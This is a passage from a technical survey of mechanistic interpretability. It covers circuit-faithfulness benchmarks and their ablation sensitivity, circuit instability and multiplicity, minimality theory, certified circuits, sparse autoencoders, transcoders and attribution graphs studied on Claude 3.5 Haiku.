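The benchmark measures f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarises the curve in two ways. CPR is the area under the curve, and is higher for circuits that do the task well. CMD is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, so a lower score is better and means the circuits behave more like the model. If f were 0.5 at every size, both scores would be 0.5. If f were 1.5 throughout, CMD would still be 0.5, but CPR would be 1.5, an excellent score.

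The two can therefore disagree about a circuit that performs a task better than the full model. In the indirect-object task, for example, a circuit without the Negative Name Movers gives the right name a higher score than the full model does. Such a circuit helps show what supports a behaviour, but it misrepresents how the model works.

In the original comparison, gradient attribution and trained switches did best, and EAP-IG had the best average. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a competition on the benchmark later that year, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well. One entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), combined several variants of EAP with edge pruning and reported the best scores on both CPR and CMD.

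In September 2026, *Matryoshka attribution* reported a large lead over the runner-up. A month later, Vaidyanathan and colleagues disputed what that lead meant. They found that on the indirect-object task in GPT-2, the Matryoshka circuits considerably overshoot the full model's performance, which raises CPR. Their own method, which scores sets of heads together so that backup heads can't hide the effect, beat the released Matryoshka circuits on CMD. Removing the circuits it found also hurt performance on the task more and damaged other tasks less.

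Methods have improved at finding small subsets of a model that support a behaviour. But a good score on MIB doesn't show that the subset is the one the model relies on, because the benchmark, like the methods, tests circuits by ablating everything else.

### How much depends on the test

Geng and colleagues tested this kind of judgement directly. They took published circuits for four tasks, randomly swapped some of their parts for parts outside the circuit, and compared pairs of the resulting circuits that were the same size. For each pair, they checked whether the circuit rated more faithful also did better on new prompts. The better circuit was the one that more often gave the model's own answer, except in the task of completing a year so that it is later than another, where it was the one that more often produced a later year. The table shows how often the worse circuit was rated more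 faithful, for three kinds of ablation.

| Task | Activations from another prompt | Average activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Later year ("from 1812 to 18…") | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing code documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On the later-year task, when activations outside the circuit were replaced with zeros, faithfulness scores identified the better circuit in a pair slightly less than half the time. In the pairs they ranked wrongly, the higher-scoring circuits produced a later year 26 percentage points less often than the better ones. When the pairs came from four automated discovery methods instead of random swaps, the error rate was between 13.2% and 24.4%, even when the replacement activations came from another prompt.

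Geng and colleagues think that ablation gives the remaining parts unfamiliar inputs, and that circuits then score higher on faithfulness if they handle these inputs well. To support this, they restored some of the intact model's signals in 100 selected cases where the ranking was wrong, which reversed the ranking in 96. Their yardstick isn't neutral, because they also used ablation, with activations from other prompts, when they measured the answers on new prompts. Some of the errors in the first column may also arise because KL divergence and answer counts measure different things. Neither point explains the jump from 4.4% to 53.4%, because only the ablation changed.

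The choice of replacement activations also affects which circuit a search finds. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on an indirect-object task at a fixed threshold. The circuits had 353 edges on average with activations from corrupted prompts and 2,195 with zeros. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for such comparisons, reported a similar problem with circuits from several model families. The circuits recovered at least 91% of the behaviour under patching, but ablation with zeros alone would have made the method look like a failure on Google's Gemma model.

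Scores also depend on whether researchers test a circuit's edges or the components those edges come from. If a search selects one of the hundreds of edges leaving a head, an edge-level test keeps only that edge, while a source-level test keeps all of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the source-level test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Much of a circuit's measured performance in such a test may therefore come from connections outside the circuit.

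### Reworded prompts and repeated searches

If a circuit is the mechanism for a task, rewording the prompts shouldn't change it much. Wu and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing a plural verb after "The books on the table". They identified the important edges separately for each of 1,000 prompts built from different sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them.

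Averaging over many templates would hide this split and produce a single circuit that may not describe either group well. Since people can phrase a task in endless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a comprehensive circuit for it. They also found no strong evidence that training models to use fewer connections helped, though one might expect such models to rely on a single circuit for all templates.

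Changes that should be irrelevant also affect which circuit is found. Chen and colleagues found that EAP selects different edges when only the names in the sentences change. ACDC's result depends on the arbitrary order in which it goes through the heads of a layer. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one of its circuits from different orders, only 174 appeared in all of them.

Other experiments found much more stable circuits. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched four models for the circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. Three searches with different random samples gave circuits that overlapped by 80% to 100%. *CircuitKIT* reports overlaps of 80% to 92% between runs of EAP-IG with different random seeds, though it counted shared components instead of shared edges. These results suggest that a search can be repeatable as long as the type of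 prompt stays the same, which is consistent with the finding that new templates bring out new circuits.

Some of the remaining instability comes from the method, and CEAP reduces it. On new samples from the same templates, its circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

### Many circuits for one task

Chen and colleagues deliberately looked for different circuits that do the same task. They used DiscoGP to find a circuit for identifying indirect objects that works when the rest of the network is set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The first circuit had 1,158 edges and the second 1,289. Both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits. On eight other tests, mostly of grammar, pairs of circuits found this way overlapped by 5% to 11% and had accuracies above 90%.

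Twenty such searches on the indirect-object task shared just 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared at least once. Even without the penalty, twenty searches shared only 20 of 6,560 edges. Chen and colleagues conclude that the usual assumption of one mechanism per task is wrong, and that several mechanisms are active at once in normal operation. These mechanisms would then differ from the Backup Name Movers, which take over only when other heads fail.

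The experiments clearly show that more than one circuit can pass the standard tests. They are weaker evidence that the model runs several separate mechanisms. Removing the first circuit left the model at 46% accuracy, about what guessing between two names would give, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. The model's accuracy may therefore depend largely on the 96 edges that the two circuits share. With only the 11 edges common to all twenty circuits, the model still got over 90% of the sentences right.

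Chen and colleagues extracted a circuit of only three edges from these 11. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer to head 7 in layer 10, then to the output, and reaches 86.7% accuracy. Yet Wang and colleagues had identified the same head as a Negative Name Mover, which lowers the score of the right name in the intact model. A possible explanation is that, with no input to determine where it attends, the head lowers the score of every name, and lowers that of "John" more because it appears twice. If so, the three edges solve the task in a way that the full model may never use.

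Chen and colleagues also found that the three edges aren't essential. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more. Searches for circuits without any of the three failed on the task as a whole, but succeeded when the researchers separated sentences that mention the recipient first from those that mention the giver first. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that circuits depend on templates.

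The overlap between circuits also depends on how strictly the behaviour is defined. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as right if the model preferred one name to the other. When they ran Edge Pruning with a similar criterion, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for all possible next words, the lowest overlap was 34%. A stricter definition evidently rules out many alternative circuits, but not all.

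### Many circuits, one mechanism?

Bayat Makou and colleagues draw a milder conclusion from similar observations. (The two teams share an author, Jingcheng Niu.) Bayat Makou's team used a copying task in which the input contains a sequence such as A B C D and later A B C, and the model has to output D. They built the sequences from tokens in four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, and added a mixed control. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

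The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. This difference, which the researchers call "phantom specialization", misleadingly suggests that the models copy rare words in a special way. Edges that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency band also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activations between rare and common tokens without disturbing the computation.

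To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue: copy from the prompt, or answer from memory. The tests found two mechanisms. This makes the negative result on copying more convincing, although it doesn't cover differences in how the models treat particular positions in the text or features inside a component.

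If several routes can carry the same information, a method that removes edges one by one has to keep some and drop others, and small differences between samples determine which it keeps. Bayat Makou and colleagues compare this to degeneracy in biology, where different structures can do the same job. Their explanation fits copying well, but it can't be assumed to apply to every case. Comparing edges can't show whether the near-zero overlap between Wu and colleagues' template groups reflects one mechanism or two. That would require testing each group's circuit on the other group's prompts.

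*CircuitKIT* reports that, on indirect object identification, methods of the EAP family recovered the heads that Wang and colleagues had described, while another method, CD-T, found an equally faithful circuit with none of those heads. The faithfulness score doesn't show whether the second circuit also removes the repeated name and copies the other, but researchers could test this.

### Limits from theory

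Better experiments may not be enough to single out one circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that Méloux and colleagues (2025) checked every candidate explanation of toy networks and found that several circuits, and several interpretations of them, could meet the usual criteria at once. This means the criteria don't make the explanation identifiable. Such an exhaustive check is possible only in very small networks, so it doesn't show how many rival explanations a language model has.

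Chen and colleagues prove that larger networks, given enough edges, must contain some very different subsets of edges that produce almost the same output. Their two main assumptions are that the effects of different edges on the output approximately add up, at least for small changes, and that the right answer leads by a clear margin, so small errors in the output don't change it. Twenty edges, for instance, have about a million subsets. If each edge adds between 0 and 1 to a score, every total lies between 0 and 20, so each interval of width 0.001 contains the totals of about 50 subsets on average.

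The theorem guarantees that such circuits exist, but not that a search will find them or that the intact model relies on more than one of them. The additivity assumption also holds only approximately for a transformer, whose layers are not linear. Still, the experiments on indirect objects show that the problem arises in practice, at least when accuracy is the only criterion.

The smallest faithful circuit is very hard to find, so we can't easily solve this problem by always choosing it. A graph with 32,000 edges has 2³²⁰⁰⁰ subsets, a number with more than 9,600 digits. If we can only test whether a given subset is faithful, and know nothing about how the results for different subsets are related, the only sure way to confirm that a faithful circuit is the smallest is to test every smaller subset.

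Adolfi and colleagues (2025) therefore considered a much weaker goal, a quasi-minimal circuit, which contains at least one part whose removal breaks it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four degrees of minimality with a small example. A network has two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1. Its six parts compute y, x, x, x⊕y, x⊕y and 0, where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. The network combines all six with ⊕, and everything cancels except y.

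| Kind of minimal circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one part breaks it | The first five parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one part breaks it | y, x, x |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of parts breaks it | x, x⊕y |
| Smallest | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | y |

The second circuit's two copies of x cancel, so both can be removed together, even though the circuit seems minimal when parts are removed one at a time. The third is also misleading, because it computes y correctly with no unnecessary parts but does so in a roundabout way that has nothing in common with the simplest circuit.

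Finding a circuit that meets a stricter standard of minimality can take far more tests. Adolfi and colleagues' method finds a quasi-minimal circuit in a number of tests proportional to the logarithm of the graph's size, about 15 for 32,000 edges. Hadad and colleagues' method finds a locally minimal circuit, but can take a number of tests proportional to the square of the graph's size, about a billion for 32,000 edges.

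Minimal circuits are easier to find if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. A locally minimal circuit is then also subset-minimal, because if one could remove two parts together, one could also remove either alone. Language models don't seem to meet this condition. In the indirect object circuit, the larger set of heads matched the full model's score less closely than the smaller set did. In practice, researchers accept circuits that are small enough to study, without knowing how much smaller they could be.

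### Circuits with guarantees

Two attempts at repair from 2026 replace some of the trial and error with proofs. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, deal with instability. Their procedure works with any discovery method:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability p, and run the search on what remains.
2. Repeat this many times and count how often each part ends up in the circuit.
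3. Include a part if its share of the votes exceeds a threshold τ, exclude it if the share of votes against it exceeds τ, and otherwise make no decision.

The decisions to include or exclude then stay the same, with high statistical confidence, for any dataset that differs from the original by at most r added, deleted or replaced examples, where r is log(1.5 − τ)/log p, rounded down. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.9, r is 4. Raising p to 0.95 increases r to 9 but leaves each search with only a twentieth of the data.

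Anani and colleagues tested this on three image classifiers and on GPT-2 small. The certified language circuits needed up to 80% fewer edges than uncertified ones and were at least as accurate, so leaving out unstable parts seems worthwhile even apart from the guarantee. But the guarantee covers changes to only a handful of examples, so it doesn't protect against the template effect that Wu and colleagues found, which involves rewording the whole dataset. It also covers only what one method does with one dataset, so a certified circuit can be one of several that work.

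Ordinary tests of faithfulness compare a circuit with the model on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead prove a bound on the difference between the two outputs for every input in a continuous region, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given one. To do this, they join the model and the circuit into one larger network and run a verification program on it. They can also prove that a circuit stays faithful whatever activations the excluded parts could take on those inputs. This addresses part of the ablation problem, because the result no longer depends on one choice of replacement values.

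In the experiments, even tiny changes to the input could break the faithfulness of circuits found by sampling. Unlike the compact proofs for very small transformers, these proofs don't require anyone to understand the circuit, so they certify that its behaviour matches the model's but don't explain how it works. They also suit images better than text because images, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts.

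Hadad and colleagues worked with vision models that are standard in verification research, not language models. The certificates of Anani and colleagues do apply to a language model, GPT-2 small, but it is about 70 times smaller than the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in MIB.

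## What do learned features and attribution graphs show?

Learned features let researchers trace part of the computation behind a single answer, even in a commercial language model. Experiments on the model itself have confirmed several of these traces. But the method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of prompts, and researchers disagree about how well the features match what the model represents.

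The circuits found in GPT-2 small consist of attention heads and whole MLP layers, each of which has many unrelated functions. Neurons are smaller units, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. If superposition is the reason, the natural units are directions in activation space that each involve many neurons. Researchers train a second network to find these directions.

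### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector x from one place in a model, turns it into a long list z of feature activations, most of them zero, and rebuilds x from the list:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are biases, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. The list is much longer than x. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, used 73,728 features for one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B model, 32 times the number of dimensions. Training minimises the average of

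‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, with weight λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features at once to rebuild x, and none of them would need to mean anything.

The penalty makes the SAE underestimate the strength of features and can make it miss weak ones. Suppose λ is 0.4 and x contains only one feature, with strength 2 and a direction of length 1. The loss is (2 − z)² + 0.4z, which is lowest at z = 1.8 rather than 2. If the strength were only 0.1, the best z would be 0, and the feature would disappear from the reconstruction. Many newer SAEs instead limit the number of active features directly.

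Learned features don't come with names, so a person or a language model usually interprets each one by looking at the passages of text that activate it most.

### Transcoders

An SAE shows which features are present at one place in the model, but not how the model computed them. Features before an MLP layer affect those after it through the layer's nonlinear neurons, so the effect of one feature on another depends on which other features are active.

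A transcoder avoids this problem by learning to predict the MLP layer's output from its input through a small number of active features. Each feature has one vector for reading from the residual stream and another for writing to it. If a feature has activation 3, and its writing vector has a dot product of 0.5 with a later feature's reading vector, it directly adds 1.5 to the later feature's total. The only nonlinear step left is the threshold that determines whether the later feature becomes active.

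Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads at one layer but can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. Its loss is

Σₗ ‖yₗ − ŷₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c‖Dᵢ‖aᵢ)

where yₗ is the true output of MLP layer l, ŷₗ is the sum of what all features up to that layer write to it, aᵢ is the activation of feature i, ‖Dᵢ‖ is the length of its writing vectors joined together, and c is a constant. The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1. A strongly active feature therefore costs little more than a moderately active one, and the penalty works roughly like a count.

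Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter traces because each feature can write to many layers at once. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in layer 1. The shorter trace is easier to read, but it misrepresents the original model if that model builds up the signal layer by layer.

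### How to build an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues worked with an 18-layer research model and with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their method goes from a prompt to a tested explanation in seven steps.

1. Replace the MLP layers with the transcoder. The result is the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the largest version had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (They used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, to leave out trivial cases.)
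2. Correct the errors. For the prompt under study, add the difference between the true MLP outputs and the transcoder's at every layer and position. Each correction becomes an "error node", which influences later features but has no inputs and no interpretation.
3. Freeze the attention. Every head keeps the attention pattern it had in the original model, and the scaling factors that normalise the residual stream stay fixed too. Features now affect each other's totals linearly.
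4. Calculate the edges. The edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times the weight between them, summed over all routes through the residual stream and the frozen heads.
5. Prune the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Keeping only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.
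6. Group similar features by hand into "supernodes". In one prompt, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but all that matters there is that it starts with D.
7. Test the graph by changing features in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

After the third step, the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error nodes would guarantee this match even if the transcoder were useless, so it is not evidence for the explanation. A better test is how much of the influence on the output passes through features instead of error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a replacement score, which counts complete paths from input to output, and a more lenient completeness score, which gives credit for each explained input to an important node. On one representative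 prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 for ordinary transcoders.

Cross-layer transcoders are expensive to train, and the same procedure works with ordinary transcoders or even the model's own neurons.

### From Dallas to Austin

The companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder of 30 million features. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer, or it could first identify the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin.

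In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital" because it promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both activate "say Austin" features, which raise the score of the correct answer, "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses the Texas features and operates alongside this two-step route.

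The researchers then tested the graph by pushing each group of features in the original model to a negative multiple of its normal value:

- Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but hardly affected "say a capital". The model named other state capitals.
- Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" and left Texas largely unchanged.
- Inhibiting "say a capital" led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

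For a more direct test, they ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they turned off the Texas features in the original Dallas prompt and turned on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, although some needed a stronger intervention.

The swap is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state, because if it had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, we would have no reason to expect Sacramento. Lindsey and colleagues also fixed their feature labels and groups before measuring the effects. However, some of the other agreement between the graph and the experiments is automatic, because their method holds activations at the altered values up to a chosen layer, and features before that layer must respond as the graph predicts.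 They therefore rely most on changes in the model's answer.

### Rhymes and sums

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, although it writes one word at a time, often chooses a rhyming word before it starts the line that will end with it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. These features also influenced the words leading up to the rhyme, since suppressing the "rabbit" features changed those words.

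When the researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green" instead, the last word changed only if they intervened at the line break. In 25 other poems they injected "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed the features.

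For 36 + 59, the graph shows two parallel routes. One estimates the sum at around 92. The other determines that the sum ends in 5, using lookup-table features such as one that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together, the two routes give 95.

The model needs this intermediate step because a feature's total, before the threshold, is one amount from the first number plus another from the second. Suppose a feature detected every sum of 5 directly, so that its total was positive for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 are made up of the same four amounts, so adding them together also gives a positive number. At least one of them must then be positive, and the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6.

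Suppressing the "ends in 6" features changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. But suppressing the "ends in 9" features gave 91 rather than the 92 expected from 6 and 6, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. When asked how it got 95, the model describes the school method of carrying the one, which doesn't match the graph.

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text with no visible sum, a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of publication can be calculated from the volume number and the year the journal started. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This shows that the model uses one circuit for several purposes, which a search restricted to arithmetic prompts could not have revealed.

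### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples because the method worked on them. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

One reason is that the transcoder misses a lot. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder left a normalised error of 21.7% with an average of 235 active features per token. Errors are larger on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues tested a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they couldn't trace why the model refused.

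A graph also shows only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a group of "can't answer" features, and features for well-known names suppress them. To explain why the model makes up an answer about someone, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but inactive features don't appear in the graph unless the researcher thinks to add them.

The features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders, which reconstruct the model better, tended to have even narrower features. Grouping features into supernodes helps, but the grouping depends on human judgement.

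The replacement model may also reach the right outputs in a different way from the original. To check, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both models. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. For pairs of features, the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. The graphs are a good source of hypotheses, but long chains need particularly careful testing.

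Finally, each graph covers only one prompt. The weights between transcoder features are the same on every prompt and could in principle reveal a general circuit, but many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together. This is the interference problem from the toy models. Ameisen and colleagues got an interpretable general circuit for two-digit addition by keeping only the features active on such sums. Weighting connections by how often features are active together also removed much of the interference, but it handles inhibition poorly, because a feature is rarely active at the same time as one it reliably suppresses.

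### Why heads attend where they do

Freezing the attention patterns hides the main step in many tasks. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The original graph shows that this "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the attention heads attended to that word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this. A head's attention score is qᵀWk, where q and k are the residual vectors at the current and the earlier position and W is the head's QK matrix. If q is a sum of features fᵢ with activations aᵢ, and k is a sum of features gⱼ with activations bⱼ, then

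qᵀWk = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ(fᵢᵀWgⱼ) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

Each term gives the contribution of one pair of features. In the Aunt Sally prompt, some heads match names in general and the names of aunts or uncles in particular. Earlier heads have marked "Sally" as an aunt's or uncle's name. When the researchers removed this mark from what the later heads could match, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

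In multiple-choice questions, the important heads attend to a "correct answer" feature, and moving the feature to another option changes the model's choice. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) used this finding to study withheld answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the prompt also stated a harmful purpose. The "correct answer" feature still favoured the right option in 93% of cases. A refusal feature was keeping the heads from attending to the "correct answer" feature, and inhibiting the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%.

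The extension has two drawbacks. To work out which heads carry an edge, Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with SAEs at every layer. Steps through MLP layers are therefore no longer linear, and the explanation may hold only very close to the prompt. Heads also divide a limited amount of attention among positions, and the method has no automatic way to find out why a head attended to some positions rather than others.

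### Counting characters

The most detailed of these studies, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. Much of the text that models train on has lines of limited width, so predicting the next token requires knowing whether the next word still fits. The model has to work this out from a list of tokens alone. The attribution graph shows features for the number of characters so far in the current line and for the line width. These activate features for the space remaining, which combine with features for the planned next word to predict either a line break or the word.

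Ten features represent the character count, each over its own range. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, for example, and another between 45 and 65. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 divide up orientations in a similar way.

Gurnee and colleagues then found a simpler description. They averaged the residual vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve. Six dimensions account for 95% of the variation among them. The ten features mark positions along this curve. Some attention heads rotate the curve to align it, at a fixed offset, with a similar curve for line widths. Each head's attention score is therefore high when the remaining space falls in a particular range. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the remaining space.

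To test this, they replaced the count's representation in the six dimensions with the average representation of another count, which changed where the model broke the line. Removing those dimensions greatly increased errors at line breaks and had little effect elsewhere. The explanation now goes beyond a causal diagram to describe an algorithm and, for the attention heads, part of how the weights implement it.

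The study supports learned features but also shows their limits. Gurnee and colleagues first tried patching and probing without the graph and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. But the features split one smooth quantity into many pieces and interactions, which the researchers call a "complexity tax". Replacing these pieces and interactions with a curve took a lot of work and was possible because a character count is easy to measure. It is much less clear what to measure for a concept like politeness.

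T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeated the analysis on openly available models and also found features that peak at particular positions. But automatic labels often omitted the features' role in counting.

### Automatic labels

Labelling and grouping features by hand is slow, so researchers have started to automate both. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* (2026) gives a language model the feature descriptions and asks it to group the features into supernodes. On 100 prompts like the Dallas one, the model formed a supernode for the intermediate step in 97, and its groups were as interpretable as human ones by automated measures. The researchers also annotated 200 graphs from Wikipedia text and had a language model pick out those worth a closer look.

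*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2026) instead uses fixed rules to group features by how they respond to a few test prompts about chosen concepts. An earlier post on the method reported average scores of 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness on two graphs about capitals. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, offers public graph tools and cross-layer transcoders for two small open models, so people outside the large companies can check such results.

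These tools depend on accurate descriptions of features, which are harder to get than they seem. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that looked like features for the colour green and were active when the prompt asked for the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature connects mainly to features for writing colours as numeric codes, and inhibiting it did change the answer when the prompt asked for the numeric code for green.

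Anthropic then had a language model rank similar-looking features, in ten groups of three to five, by how likely they were to affect the answer. A score of 0 means the model always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing gives 0.5. Given the passages that activated each feature most, the model scored 0.457, hardly better than chance. Adding the words each feature promotes and its connections to later features improved the score to 0.355. The test was small, but it suggests that the usual way of labelling features is a poor guide to what they do.

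### Does the model use these features?

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare an SAE's features with. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial data from 3,200 known features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, four kinds of SAE accounted for 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

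This result is worrying because the data fitted the superposition hypothesis perfectly, and SAEs could recover the features in some conditions. When all features were equally common, an SAE with a strict limit on active features recovered 99.9% of them. Another with a looser limit recovered only 3 of the 3,200, yet still reconstructed the data reasonably well.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models with some parts held at or near their random starting values. Here is how these restricted SAEs compared with fully trained ones on four standard tests:

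| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variation accounted for | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability, by automatic scoring | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted changes to the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A dictionary can therefore do well on these tests without having learned much about the model's own directions, so a good score isn't enough to validate it. The restricted SAEs were not entirely random, though. In one version, each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting point, which leaves considerable room to learn, and in every version some other part trained freely. The experiment also doesn't show that fully trained features are meaningless, and it didn't cover transcoders or attribution graphs, where swapping Texas for California is a more specific test than any in the table.

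Several studies cited by Korznikov and colleagues, including Paulo and Belrose (2025), found that SAEs are also highly sensitive to their random initial values and settings. If two SAEs trained on the same model produce different lists of features, at least one list can't be the model's own. But some features are more robust. Those that track character counts appeared in dictionaries of different sizes, although some split into narrower versions.

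In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a more practical test of whether SAEs help detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with tricks that were not in the training data. They compared SAE features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's raw activations. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. No single SAE feature could fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new tricks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

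Smith and colleagues had expected a classifier based on a few meaningful concepts to generalise better, but later became less confident of this. If they were wrong, the comparison is weaker evidence against SAEs. The model may also have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe succeeds by mixing many concepts. Still, the result agrees with other work. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found no consistent gain from adding SAEs to simple methods for detecting concepts. In a post on lessons from that work, the researchers recall that SAEs often looked promising until compared with a strong enough method.

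Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. This probe did significantly worse on the new tricks than one trained on the original activations, so the part that the SAE leaves out contains information about harmful intent. The study of withheld answers also suggests that this part matters, since reconstruction errors interacted with the refusal feature in ways that Anthropic could not fully explain. In the artificial data, the features that SAEs missed were mostly the rare ones. A safety check that reads only the named features could therefore miss something important.

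After these results, Smith and colleagues made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, but they still recommend SAEs for exploring puzzling behaviour when nobody knows what to look for. A linear probe can't do this, because someone has to choose the concept and label examples first. In the same project, SAE features quickly helped the researchers notice that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, which a classifier could have relied on. They think they could have found this in other ways.

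In its June 2026 update, Anthropic similarly calls SAEs valuable for finding out which internal states accompany worrying behaviour, but adds that many features are "boring" and that even a short conversation can produce thousands of activations to look through. Anthropic also describes an SAE trained on activations averaged over a whole conversational turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred this SAE's features as a description of the turn 77% of the time. But they were less specific, identifying the right turn among ten only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary features.

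## Are single neurons readable after all?

Most neurons in recent language models seem to be much easier to describe than researchers thought in 2023. The size of the difference is unclear, because the widely quoted rise from 2% to 90% compares different models and different standards. Describing neurons one at a time is also far from enough to understand a network, since a large model may need hundreds of thousands of them to predict a single token.

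### Why researchers gave up on neurons

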